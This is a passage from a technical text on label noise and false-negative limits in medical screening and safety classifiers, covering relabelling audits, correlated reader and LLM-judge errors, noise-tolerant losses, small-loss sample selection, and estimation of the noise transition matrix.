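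When an image reader disagrees with a dataset label, either may be wrong. The doctor who writes a report knows the patient's history, and an image reader without it may be unable to tell consolidation from other kinds of shadow. Other labels look clearly excessive. Two radiologists re-read 120 public X-rays for *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. They changed 18 "lung cancer" labels to "no finding".

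Errors in diagnosis codes are mostly missed cases. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a systematic review, found that codes are usually right about who does not have a condition but vary widely in how many real cases they capture. In an extreme example, *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients* found that Japanese hospital codes had a sensitivity of 4.1% and a specificity of 99.9%. The milder the case, the more likely the codes were to miss it. One suggested reason for the undercoding is that hospitals gain nothing financially by coding this complication.

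### Graders who see too much

Human graders can err in the opposite direction. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway*, a nurse or optometrist graded 300 cases for diabetic eye disease, and an ophthalmologist graded the same cases. They agreed on 278. If the ophthalmologist was correct, the nurse or optometrist missed 2 of the 169 people with the disease and found disease in 14 of the 131 without it. That gives p = 167/181, or 92%, and q = 2/119, or 1.7%.

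Thirteen of the 14 false positives were "mild", so most of the error is between no disease and mild disease. If "positive" means disease serious enough for referral, p rises to 98% and q falls to 1%. The looser definition, which counts mild disease as positive, is still a concern because the healthy eyes mislabelled under it presumably look slightly diseased. They are therefore not a random sample of healthy eyes, and the reassuring result for random false positives does not apply to them.

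### Labels written by language models

Language models now label much of the data for training and testing harmful-content filters, where "positive" means harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) contains a small audit of one of these models, GPT-4o-mini. Two researchers relabelled 100 responses that the model had judged unsafe and 100 that it had judged safe, without seeing its verdicts. They found 1 safe response in the first group and 13 unsafe ones in the second. So p is 99% (95% interval: 95% to nearly 100%) and q is 13% (7% to 21%).

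The paper calls its harm rates "mild under-estimates" on this basis, which does not follow. For one of its trained models, the recorded rate on one benchmark is 10%. If 13% of the remaining responses are harmful too, the true rate is

0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 21.6%,

and the labeller has missed more than half of the harmful responses. The q for that particular model may well be lower, since the audit sample also included models without safety training. But a modest q combined with a large pool of recorded negatives can hide most of the positives.

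Disguised harm, like a faint tumour, seems more likely to be missed in labelling. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training filters, without showing them the original labels. The students changed 27.5% of the labels, moving 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, which may hide a request inside a story or a role-play, 18.7% went from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts.

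These rates do not describe the whole dataset, because the researchers chose only prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier. Some of the changes are probably new mistakes, since the students' agreement with one another had a kappa of only 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Still, a classifier trained on their labels did slightly better than one trained on the originals (an average F1 of 0.811 against 0.800), which is some evidence that the relabelling helped.

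### Why two readers can agree and both be wrong

A cheap way to check labels is to have a second reader label the same cases and trust the labels where both agree. This works poorly for faint positives, because whatever makes the first reader miss a case tends to make the second miss it too.

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, studied 401,682 English women whose mammograms two readers had assessed independently. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones. Follow-up then showed who had cancer at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. For the 1,279 such women at their first screen, the decisions were:

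| | Second reader recalled | Second reader did not |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalled | 687 | 51 |
| First reader did not | 80 | 461 |

Among women with cancer, the second reader failed to recall 7% of those the first reader recalled and 85% of those the first reader did not. The first reader alone caught 51 cancers, the second alone caught 80, and both caught 687. An auditor who had only these counts and assumed independent errors would estimate that both readers missed about 6 cancers (51 × 80/687), when they actually missed 461.

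That comparison is somewhat unfair, because 387 of the 1,279 cancers were found only at the next round, and some of them may not have existed at the first. But even if all 387 were among the 461, removing them leaves 74, which is 12 times the estimate. The result is similar for later screens, where the estimate was 28 and the count was 2,464, with at least 347 left after the same subtraction.

*Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) models the log-odds that a reader recalls a woman with cancer as the sum of a term for the reader and a term for the case. The case term is the same for every reader. A faint tumour lowers it, which makes both readers more likely to miss the cancer, so their errors correlate even if they never confer.

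In the running example, suppose each of two radiologists overlooks half of the positives who score under 1, and a case counts as positive if either flags it. If they overlook cases independently within that group, a quarter of these positives are still missed, and the naive threshold gives a true FNR of 6.4%. If they overlook the same cases, the second radiologist changes nothing and the FNR stays at 9.2%.

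Replacing the second human with a machine is no sure remedy. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 18 interval cancers that screening had missed, and the AI tool marked the right place in only 3. Language models also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges,

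n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ̄),

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ the average correlation. Ten judges come to about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate, erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

The evidence conflicts on whether mixing vendors helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlation between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation across companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

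High agreement between readers may only mean that they used the same source. In the study by Fytas and colleagues, two radiologists labelling consolidation from the same reports reached a kappa of 0.94, but the kappa between those labels and the image labels was about 0.22. Relabelling should therefore use information that the original labeller lacked, such as a biopsy, several years of follow-up or a different kind of scan.

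### The relabelling audit

The audit has five steps:

1. Define a positive, and choose a source that can detect the faint ones.
2. Split the recorded positives and the recorded negatives into strata by model score, and by site or patient group if the numbers allow. Draw a random sample from each stratum.
3. Relabel the sample blind, in random order.
4. Weight each stratum by its size in the full data, and estimate p and q with intervals.
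5. Within each true class, test whether the chance of a wrong record varies with score, site or group.

Recorded negatives need the larger sample because positives among them are rare. If q is 1%, a sample of 100 contains no positives 37% of the time. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* has the right design, with chart reviews of patients both with and without each diagnosis code, but it used only 50 charts to check for missed diagnoses. Even if none of those 50 had a missed diagnosis, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

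The scores should come from a model that was not trained on the cases being scored. Otherwise a case may score low only because the model memorized its negative label. The auditor should also relabel some cases where a model's prediction matches the recorded label, not just the cases where they differ, which are the ones confident learning targets. A model may predict negative for a faint positive that was wrongly recorded as negative, so relabeling only the mismatches would miss that error.

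Blinding matters because people tend to accept a plausible label once they have seen it. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists saw labels that a language model had extracted and were told to choose "Agree Mostly" if the labels were plausible. This is a reasonable way to remove glaring errors, but it probably understates the error rate. Reviewers may also have missed errors in *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark of 1,000 AI agent runs, where a full human review of the existing labels changed only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts. The labels may be good, but it is hard to know without blinding.

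Other audits can find errors in only one direction. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people reviewed items that the dataset had labeled safe but a model had flagged as violations. They reversed the label only if all three agreed with the model's reasoning. The resulting rates of 14.67% for the BeaverTails dataset and 14.44% for ToxicChat are evidence of lost positives, but this design could not have revealed safe items labeled as violations.

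**A worked example.** A screening archive holds 20,000 people, 2,000 of them recorded as positive. The auditors split both groups into high and low scores and relabel 1,300 people with long-term follow-up and biopsies. (The numbers are invented.)

| Recorded label, score | People | Relabelled | Truly positive | Estimated positives in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, high | 1,600 | 200 | 190 | 1,520 |
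| Positive, low | 400 | 200 | 120 | 240 |
| Negative, high | 3,000 | 300 | 6 | 60 |
| Negative, low | 15,000 | 600 | 6 | 150 |

The last column scales each sample up to its stratum. It gives p = 1,760/2,000 = 88%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 91%, and q = 210/18,000 = 1.2%, with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 2%. Of an estimated 1,970 true positives, 210 are recorded as negative, so ρ₊ is 11%.

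If the noise were class-conditional, a p of 88% would mean that the naive method errs on the safe side. We can check whether it is by comparing true positives at the two score levels. Among high scorers, 60 of 1,580 (3.8%) have a negative record, compared with 150 of 390 (38%) among low scorers. The odds ratio is 15.8. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two counts of six, so the standard error of the log odds ratio is about √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.58. The log of 15.8 is 2.76, almost five standard errors from zero, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 5 to 49. We therefore can't assume class-conditional noise here. With a 5% limit, the worst-case bound given earlier allows a true FNR of up to 16%.

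It is easy to get this test wrong by using the raw counts or by comparing q across strata. The auditors checked one in 10 of the high-scoring negatives but only one in 25 of the low-scoring ones, so each missed case in the low group represents more people. The raw counts don't account for this. In the sample, 6 of 196 high-scoring positives (3.1%) and 6 of 126 low-scoring positives (4.8%) have a negative record, which looks like no difference. Comparing q is misleading because q also depends on how many healthy people are in the stratum. It is 2% for high scores and 1% for low scores, but the low scorers' q is lower only because their stratum has so many healthy people, not because their labels are better.

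Ferrao and colleagues' comparison of adversarial and other prompts has the second weakness. It divides by all prompts rather than only the truly harmful ones, so part of the gap may arise because the two groups contain different shares of harmful prompts. They also divided the score range into six bands and assigned each to a different student, so a trend with score could be a difference between students. Relabellers should therefore receive cases at random.

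In the worked example, the same calculation for healthy people gives a false positive record rate of 2.6% among high scorers and 1.1% among low scorers. The higher rate among high scorers suggests healthy look-alikes, which also raise the true FNR.

A negative result from this test is weaker evidence than a positive one, because an audit of this size would detect a true odds ratio of 2 only about one time in five. The audit also cannot detect dependence on an unmeasured feature, or on faintness so extreme that the better source misses the case too. Class-conditional noise is therefore a poor default assumption. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) used a hypothesis test to conclude that noise in a real dataset is unlikely to depend on class alone. The tests in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang, 2021) don't settle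 the matter, because they check whether the two classes have different error rates.

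## Training without the transition matrix

Relabelling enough cases to estimate how the labels go wrong is expensive, and many projects have only the recorded labels. Under class-conditional noise, these are enough to learn the best scoring function but not to find the threshold at which the true FNR is 5%.

### What noisy labels preserve

For any case, let L be its density among true positives divided by its density among true negatives. The odds that the case is truly positive are L·π/(1 − π), so ranking cases by L is the same as ranking them by their true probability of disease. Each recorded group is a mixture of the two true classes, and the corresponding ratio for recorded labels is

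L_rec = (pL + 1 − p)/(qL + 1 − q).

The slope of L_rec with respect to L is (p − q)/(qL + 1 − q)², which is positive whenever p > q. The odds of a positive record are L_rec·r/(1 − r), so when p > q, the probability of a positive record rises with the true probability of disease. Menon and colleagues proved this in 2015 for any mix of recorded positives and negatives, so the result also covers studies that collected fixed numbers of each.

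By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best classifier for any false-negative limit flags the cases with L above some threshold. L_rec ranks cases in the same order, so a model trained without T to estimate the recorded probability well gives all of these classifiers as its threshold varies.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, behaves similarly:

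recorded AUC − ½ = (p − q)·(true AUC − ½).

The scoring function with the higher recorded AUC therefore has the higher true AUC. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) also concludes that training for AUC does not require knowing the noise rates. The signal is weaker, however, because the factor p − q shrinks real differences between models while sampling error remains. When Menon and colleagues gave 20% of positives and 40% of negatives the wrong training label, the AUC on correctly labelled test cases fell from 97.5% to 95.1% for spam detection and from 99.1% to 98.8% for handwritten digits.

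The true FNR at a given threshold is a different matter. If p and q are known, it follows from the recorded rates:

FNR = [(1 − q)·recorded FNR − (1 − p)·recorded specificity]/(p − q).

Without further assumptions, the same data can fit many transition matrices. Suppose the scores of recorded negatives follow N(0,1), and those of recorded positives are a mixture of 85% N(2,1) and 15% N(0,1). Every label may be right, with 15% of ill people having a form of the disease that leaves the score unchanged. Alternatively, the scores of all ill people may follow N(2,1), and 15% of the recorded positives may be healthy. The best ranking is the same in both cases, but a threshold of 0.355 misses 13.8% of ill people in the first and 5.0% in the second. More records would not show which case is true.

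A limit on workload avoids this problem. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, maximizes the share of positives caught while flagging at most a fixed share of all cases. The flagged share is visible without any labels, so a correct ranking is all that the method needs. A clinic that can follow up 42% of its patients should flag the 42% with the highest scores, and no other rule based on the score would catch more disease. It still would not know what share it misses. (If 10% of patients are ill with scores from N(2,1), and the rest follow N(0,1), flagging 42% puts the threshold at 0.355.)

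### Where the ranking breaks

With three classes, even class-conditional noise can change the order in which a model ranks patients. Suppose a scan shows cancer, a benign lump or healthy tissue. The records label 90% of cancers and 30% of benign lumps as cancer, but no healthy tissue. Patient A has a 40% chance of cancer and a 60% chance of healthy tissue, so the chance of a cancer record is 0.9 × 40% = 36%. Patient B has a 30% chance of cancer and a 70% chance of a benign lump, so the chance is 0.9 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 48%. A model that fits the records perfectly ranks B above A, although A is more likely to have cancer.

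Wrong labels would not change the ranking for cancer if benign lumps and healthy tissue were equally likely to be recorded as cancer. The most accurate classifier requires a stricter condition. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that it stays the same for every possible distribution only if all wrong labels are equally likely, whatever the true class.

Merging benign lumps and healthy tissue into a "no cancer" class does not help, because the chance of a false cancer record then varies within the merged class, which makes the noise case-dependent. A simpler two-class example has two hospitals, neither of which records healthy people as positive. The first overlooks 40% of cancers, so a patient there with a 60% chance of cancer has a 36% chance of a positive record. The second overlooks 10%, so a patient there with a 50% chance of cancer has a 45% chance of a positive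 record.

Some case-dependent noise does preserve the ranking. Menon and colleagues (2016) show that three conditions are together sufficient. First, the error probabilities depend on the case only through a score that ranks cases correctly. Second, neither error probability falls as the case's true probability of being positive approaches one half from either side. Third, the difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ never rises as the score rises.

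If the two classes are equally common, the earlier example in which radiologists overlook half of the positives who score under 1 meets these conditions, so its ranking is intact. The naive method still has a true FNR of 9.2%, which shows that preserving the ranking is not enough to keep the FNR within the limit.

In an appendix, Scott suggests otherwise for this kind of noise. Scott assumes that no healthy person has a positive record and that the healthier an ill person looks, the more likely the records are to miss them. Scott concludes that a limit on the error rate of the ill class carries over from recorded to true labels, because recorded positives have the same distribution as true positives. The two distributions match only if the records miss ill people at random. The radiologist example fits Scott's assumptions, except that the miss rate rises in a single step instead of steadily,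 and it breaks the limit.

### Losses that tolerate random errors

Training minimizes a loss, which measures how badly a model's output fits a label. Neural networks usually use cross-entropy, −log u, where u is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. This loss grows without limit as u approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence on training.

A loss is symmetric if, for any model output, its values over all possible labels add up to a constant C. One example is 1 − u, where u is the probability the model assigns to the given label. This is the mean absolute error up to a constant factor. With two labels, its values are 1 − u and u, which add up to 1. Menon and colleagues' 2016 paper lists the zero-one loss, which counts errors, and two others.

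To see why the condition helps, suppose that each of two labels is wrong with the same probability e. If a case has loss ℓ under its true label, it has loss C − ℓ under the other one, and its expected loss is

(1 − e)·ℓ + e·(C − ℓ) = (1 − 2e)·ℓ + e·C.

For the zero-one loss, this is the earlier formula for the disagreement rate. Other symmetric losses also preserve the ordering of models if e is below one half. With K classes, the same argument works up to an error rate of (K − 1)/K if all wrong labels are equally likely. Menon and colleagues extend it to two-class noise that varies between cases, as long as both classes have the same error probability for any given case and the model is flexible enough.

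This result is of little use for keeping a false-negative limit. It requires equal error rates, which the audits described earlier seldom found. With unequal rates, the loss on true positives is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ₊ and the loss on true negatives by 1 − 2ρ₋. If the records miss 30% of positives and contain no false ones, a missed positive counts 40% as much as a false alarm. In the running example with equally common classes, the threshold with the lowest expected zero-one loss then moves from 1 to 1.46, and the FNR rises from 16% to 29%. Correcting the loss with an estimate of T can undo this reweighting, but that only recovers the most accurate classifier, which has an FNR of 16%.

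There is a less obvious problem with the scores. If h is the probability that a case has a positive record, and ℓ₊ is the loss under a positive label, the expected loss is

h·ℓ₊ + (1 − h)·(C − ℓ₊) = (2h − 1)·ℓ₊ + (1 − h)·C.

The best output depends only on whether h is above or below one half. It is the output with the smallest ℓ₊ if h is above one half and the one with the largest ℓ₊ if h is below. In a population where 1% are ill, a perfectly trained model would give 90% of ill people the same score as nearly everyone healthy, so the only way to meet a 5% false-negative limit would be to flag everybody. Real networks produce graded scores because training never reaches this optimum, but the theory gives no reason to trust how those scores rank people.

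Bounded losses such as generalized cross-entropy are a compromise between cross-entropy and a symmetric loss. Generalized cross-entropy is (1 − uˢ)/s, with s between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as s goes to zero and equals the symmetric loss 1 − u at s = 1. With s = 0.7 and two labels, the losses for the two labels add up to between 1.10 and 1.43, so the condition for symmetry nearly holds. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives a best output whose odds are the odds of h raised to the power 1/(1 − s). This keeps the order of the cases, so generalized cross-entropy is a better choice than a symmetric loss if a separate step will set the threshold. However, it squeezes low scores together. With s = 0.7, a 3% probability becomes about 0.001%.

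### Peer loss

*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) proposes a loss designed to tolerate unequal label error rates without needing to know them. For each training example, peer loss takes the ordinary loss and subtracts the loss between the model's prediction for a second, random example and the recorded label of a third. A model that always predicts the most common label gains nothing, because its prediction matches a random example's label as often as the example's own.

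Class-conditional noise has two effects on the expected ordinary loss. It multiplies the loss by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, and it adds a term that depends on the predictions but not on the true labels. The subtracted part contains exactly the same additional term, so the two cancel:

expected peer loss on noisy labels = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·expected peer loss on true labels.

The best model is therefore the same for both sets of labels. But peer loss does not measure average error. If the ordinary loss is the zero-one loss, the expected peer loss on true labels works out as

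2π(1 − π)·(FNR + FPR − 1).

Liu and Guo point out that minimizing it means minimizing FNR + FPR. In the running example, this sum is smallest at a threshold of 1 whatever the prevalence, so a perfectly trained model misses 16% of positives.

Changing the weights would require information that peer loss is designed not to need. Menon and colleagues' 2015 paper shows that, up to scaling, FNR + FPR is the only weighted sum of the two error rates whose recorded value is always a straight-line function of its true value. Liu and Guo offer a version with an adjustable weight, α (not an error limit), on the subtracted part, which recovers the most accurate classifier when the classes are unequal. The correct weight depends on the noise rates, so they tune it on held-out noisy labels. Tuning it for an FNR of 5% instead would require knowing the true FNR to tell whether the target had been met.

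The peer loss experiments measure accuracy on small public data sets with artificial label noise. Peer loss often beat a correction that used the true noise rates. But on an image data set with error rates of 20% and 40%, its accuracy was 67%, compared with 86% for a rival loss. On the German credit data, with error rates of 10% and 30%, peer loss raised accuracy from 65% to 73%. However, 700 of the 1,000 cases are negative, so a classifier that flags nobody would score about 70% while missing every positive case.

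### Keeping the examples with small losses

Large networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels, so a mislabelled example usually has a large loss early in training. Co-teaching uses this by training two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The designer chooses what share to discard, usually from an estimate of the overall noise rate. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes small loss as the most common criterion for selecting examples.

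A faint tumour with a correct label also has a large loss, so selection by loss cannot distinguish it from a labelling error. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports an extreme case on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes, with case-dependent noise in 20% of the labels. Co-teaching kept almost all correctly labelled examples of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled example of two small classes. Its accuracy on both was zero, an FNR of 100%. DISC, a newer method that adapts its selection to each example, did the same to one of the two classes.

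In the dataset's standard coding, these two classes are dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, which are benign, so these results do not show missed cancers. The errors occurred because correctly labelled examples from these classes had larger losses than most of the mislabelled ones, and the same cause would apply to any rare condition.

The running example shows why it matters that the disease is rare. Suppose 10% of people are ill and the records miss 20% of them at random, with no false positives, so 2% of all labels are wrong. Suppose also that the model outputs the exact probability of disease, and we discard the 2% of examples with the largest cross-entropy. About 80% of the discarded examples are correctly recorded positives. This removes 20% of all recorded positives (those who score below 1.16) but only 15% of the wrong labels.

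Setting the threshold so that 5% of the remaining positives fall below it then gives a true FNR of 24%. Without selection, the true FNR would have been 5.0%, because the original errors were random. Selecting by loss makes the errors non-random, which pushes the FNR over the limit.

Several papers propose fixes. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) finds that losses in different classes are not comparable, and recommends ranking examples within each class. This avoids losing whole classes but still discards the faintest positives first. Discarding 2% of each recorded class in the example above would give an FNR of 6.9%. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses* averages losses over several rounds and gives some large-loss examples another chance to be selected. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023)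 also argues against simply discarding large-loss examples, and notes that wrong labels remain among the selected ones.

The type of noise also matters. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024), which studies images that can have several labels at once, concludes that small-loss selection alone can handle uniform errors but not a complex mixture of errors.

Selection is much less dangerous if it affects only the scoring function. The umbrella algorithm can use any scores, so under class-conditional noise its guarantee still holds if the held-out recorded positives did not go through selection. A network trained after selection has removed the faint positives will probably rank them badly, which leads to more false alarms.

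### Plain training on pretrained features

Zhu and colleagues argue for ignoring the label noise. They take features from a model trained without these labels, then fit a linear classifier to the recorded labels as if they were correct. The noisy labels cannot distort the features, and the linear classifier has little capacity to memorize individual errors.

Their theory measures how much of the signal survives at each case. With two classes, this "relative signal strength" is

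(recorded probability − ½)/(true probability − ½),

or zero if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. Let ε be the share of cases where the strength is at or below some level κ. Plain training then has an average error at most ε above the best possible, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for small κ. They also prove that without further assumptions no method can guarantee much better. With K classes, any method has an unavoidable excess of at least ε(K − 1)/K in the worst case.

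This is a strong result about accuracy, but it does not extend to a false-negative limit, because when positives are rare a classifier can miss many of them and still have a low average error. The measure is also centred on a probability of one half, far from a typical screening cut-off. For the clinic with the 2.97% cut-off, the recorded probability at that risk is 2.08%, which gives a relative signal strength of 1.02. This is slightly better than with correct labels, yet the clinic still broke its limit.

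Plain training still has an advantage over symmetric losses, selection and the zero-one version of peer loss. Logistic regression estimates the probability that a case is recorded as positive, and under class-conditional noise that probability ranks cases correctly. Plain training is therefore enough for anyone who can set the threshold separately, as long as the model can represent the noisy probabilities reasonably well.

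A logistic curve generally cannot do so exactly. Menon and colleagues (2016) used an algorithm called Isotron, which learns the shape of the curve together with the linear score. With 45% of labels flipped, mostly on hard cases, Isotron distinguished handwritten sixes from sevens with 81% accuracy, compared with 69% for ridge regression. With 16% flipped, both reached about 99%.

### Results on benchmarks

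The best-known test with real human errors is CIFAR-N, in which crowd workers relabelled small photographs of everyday objects. Zhu and colleagues fitted logistic regression to features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. On the 100-class version, their accuracy was 83.2%, against 73.8% for ProMix, the best earlier method they list. On the noisiest 10-class labels, 40% of which are wrong, ProMix was slightly ahead, at 96.3% to 95.7%. The comparison reflects differences in features as much as in how the methods handle noise, since DINOv2 had learned from far more images, while the earlier methods learned their features from CIFAR itself.

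Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) report in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* that selection methods often outperform corrections based on T for networks trained from start to finish. They also report that in long training, even a correction with the exact T ends up no better than ignoring the noise. They note that leading selection methods add ensembles, semi-supervised learning and heavy data augmentation, so selection may not account for all of their advantage.

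CIFAR-N is also an easy setting because the true class of a photograph, such as a truck or a frog, is nearly certain from its features. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the true class is fully certain for every case, label noise doesn't change which classifier is most accurate, as long as the correct label remains the most likely one for each case. With ten classes, that allows nearly 90% of labels to be wrong. Even for the noisiest CIFAR-N labels, the estimated share of cases with no usable signal was at most 4%. Early tumours and healthy tissue overlap much more. The benchmark's classes are also equally common and its headline figure is average accuracy, so a high score is weak evidence of a low FNR for a rare condition.

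## Estimating the transition matrix and correcting with it

Finding the threshold that meets the limit requires some knowledge of p and q, or of the transition matrix T. Many methods try to estimate these from the recorded labels alone, to avoid an audit. They all rely on an assumption about the true classes that the data cannot confirm, and the usual assumption makes the estimated FNR too low.

### Many noise rates fit the same data

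Let g₊ and g₋ be the score distributions of true positives and true negatives. Under class-conditional noise, the recorded groups are mixtures:

recorded positives = p·g₊ + (1 − p)·g₋

recorded negatives = q·g₊ + (1 − q)·g₋.

Now suppose that a share ε of ill people look exactly like healthy people, so that the true positives really follow g₊′ = (1 − ε)·g₊ + ε·g₋. Solving this for g₊ and substituting gives

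recorded positives = p′·g₊′ + (1 − p′)·g₋, with p′ = p/(1 − ε),

and the same for recorded negatives with q′ = q/(1 − ε). The weights still add up to one, and none is negative as long as ε is at most 1 − p. Both accounts therefore predict the same records, however many there are. (Zhang and colleagues make the same argument with the flip rates ρ₊ and ρ₋ as mixture weights, but those add up to one only if the two rates are equal.)

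In the running example with p = 0.85 and q = 0, the naive threshold was −0.52. The first and last rows below are the two accounts of these records from the previous section, and the rows between them fit equally well:

| Assumed p | Ill people who score like healthy people | True FNR at −0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | none | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.95 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 1.00 | 15% | 5.0% |

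In the last row the naive threshold is exactly right. p cannot be below 0.85, because that would require a negative number of ill people at the lowest scores.

The FNR depends on p and q only through one number, κ = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Blanchard and colleagues rewrite the recorded positives as a mixture of true positives, with weight 1 − κ, and recorded negatives, with weight κ. Written with κ, the earlier formula for the true FNR becomes

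FNR = (recorded FNR − κ·recorded specificity)/(1 − κ).

For any useful classifier, the recorded specificity is larger than the recorded FNR, so a larger κ means a lower FNR. The naive method amounts to setting κ = 0. If a method overestimates κ, its FNR estimate will be too low.

### Anchor points and irreducibility

An anchor point is a case that certainly belongs to one class. If a patient is certainly ill, the probability of a positive record is 1 − ρ₊, and if a patient is certainly healthy, it is ρ₋. One anchor point for each class is enough to determine T if these probabilities are known.

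Mutual irreducibility, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, is a slightly weaker condition. It requires that neither true distribution can be written as a mixture that includes the other. This means that L, the ratio of the two densities, must come arbitrarily close to zero for some cases and grow without limit for others. The running example meets this condition because its two normal distributions have equal variances and different means, even though no score makes illness or health certain.

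For any pair of recorded distributions, exactly one solution satisfies both this condition and p > q. Blanchard and colleagues prove that this solution has the largest total label noise, (1 − p) + q, and the greatest separation between the true classes. They call it maximal denoising. It also has the largest κ consistent with the data, and hence the lowest FNR. It is the first row of the table above.

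A second theorem supports this choice by showing that it is the only rule that gives an answer for every pair of distinct recorded distributions, treats the classes symmetrically, responds continuously to the amount of noise, and recovers the same true distributions after a little more contamination. These requirements are sensible for a general method, but none of them reflects that one kind of error is worse than the other. Restricting the true distributions to a particular family can lead to a different answer, and the density-ratio assumption in a later section is such a restriction.

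For the FNR, only half of the condition matters, which is that almost no ill people look as healthy as the healthiest cases. Medical data can easily violate this. Many of the interval cancers that Nanaa and colleagues reviewed were invisible on the earlier mammogram. If such cancers count as positives, some ill women look just like healthy ones, and maximal denoising will treat their correct labels as errors.

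Maximal denoising can also fail without any invisible disease. Suppose every label is correct, but the scores of ill people vary more than those of healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The minimum of L is then 0.135, at a score of −1.6, so the method wrongly estimates that 13.5% of the recorded positives are healthy. At the threshold where the true FNR is 5.0%, the estimated FNR is 0.8%. A clinic that raised the threshold until the estimate was 5% would miss 12.5% of ill people. The problem shrinks quickly as the classes move apart. With means four units apart instead of two, the minimum of L is only 0.001.

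### Reading the matrix off the most extreme cases

The best-known estimator of T comes from Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. It extends earlier two-class methods to any number of classes:

1. Train a network on the recorded labels, without any correction.
2. For each class, find the case to which the network gives the highest probability of that recorded label, and treat it as an anchor point. The cases searched need no labels, so extra unlabelled data can help.
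3. Use the network's probabilities at that case as the class's row of T.

The single highest probability is sensitive to outliers, so Patrini and colleagues usually took the case at the 97th percentile. This can be a poor anchor for a rare class. Suppose that 10% of people in the running example are ill, that 30% of ill people have a negative record, and that 2% of healthy people have a positive one. The 97th percentile is then a score of about 2.64, where the probability of disease is only 75% and the probability of a positive record is 53%. Even with a perfectly trained network, the estimate of ρ₊ would be 47% instead of 30%.

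Surprisingly, that error does little harm to the FNR. With r for the share of recorded positives, κ can also be written as

κ = [ρ₋/(1 − ρ₋)]·[(1 − r)/r],

which does not contain ρ₊. Healthy people are plentiful, so the estimator finds good anchors for them and puts ρ₋ at 2.03%. At the correct threshold of 0.355, it then reports an FNR of 4.8% instead of 5.0%.

Errors in ρ₋ are much more serious. If the estimate is 2.5% instead of 2%, the reported FNR at the same threshold falls to 0.8%. If it is 1.5%, the reported FNR rises to 8.6%. Few networks estimate small probabilities to within half a percentage point, especially for the handful of cases with the most extreme predictions.

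### Estimating a mixture proportion

Blanchard and colleagues estimate κ directly. Under irreducibility, κ is the largest share of the recorded-negative distribution that fits inside the recorded-positive one. Estimating such a share is called mixture proportion estimation. Here, κ equals the smallest ratio, over all groups of cases, of the share of recorded positives that fall in the group to the share of recorded negatives that do. It is also the slope of the best ROC curve on the recorded labels at its upper right corner, where the classifier flags all but the healthiest-looking cases.

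Blanchard and colleagues' practical version trains a kernel logistic regression on 20% of the data. It uses the rest to build an ROC curve with exact binomial margins for sampling error, then takes the smallest slope between the corner and any other point. They compared it with a method that uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the estimated probabilities. The table shows results for artificial waveforms, with 1,000 cases per recorded class, and for handwritten digits, with 2,000.

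| Data | True 1 − p | Slope estimate | Extreme-probability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 25% | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| Waveforms | 5% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Digits | 25% | 25.7% | 5.6% |
| Digits | 5% | 6.0% | 4.8% |

The slope estimates are clearly better, but all four are too high, partly by design. The theoretical version of the estimator adds a margin to the recorded positives in each group and subtracts one from the recorded negatives, which makes it an upper bound on κ with high probability. An upper bound on κ gives a lower bound on the FNR, but enforcing a false-negative limit requires an upper bound on the FNR.

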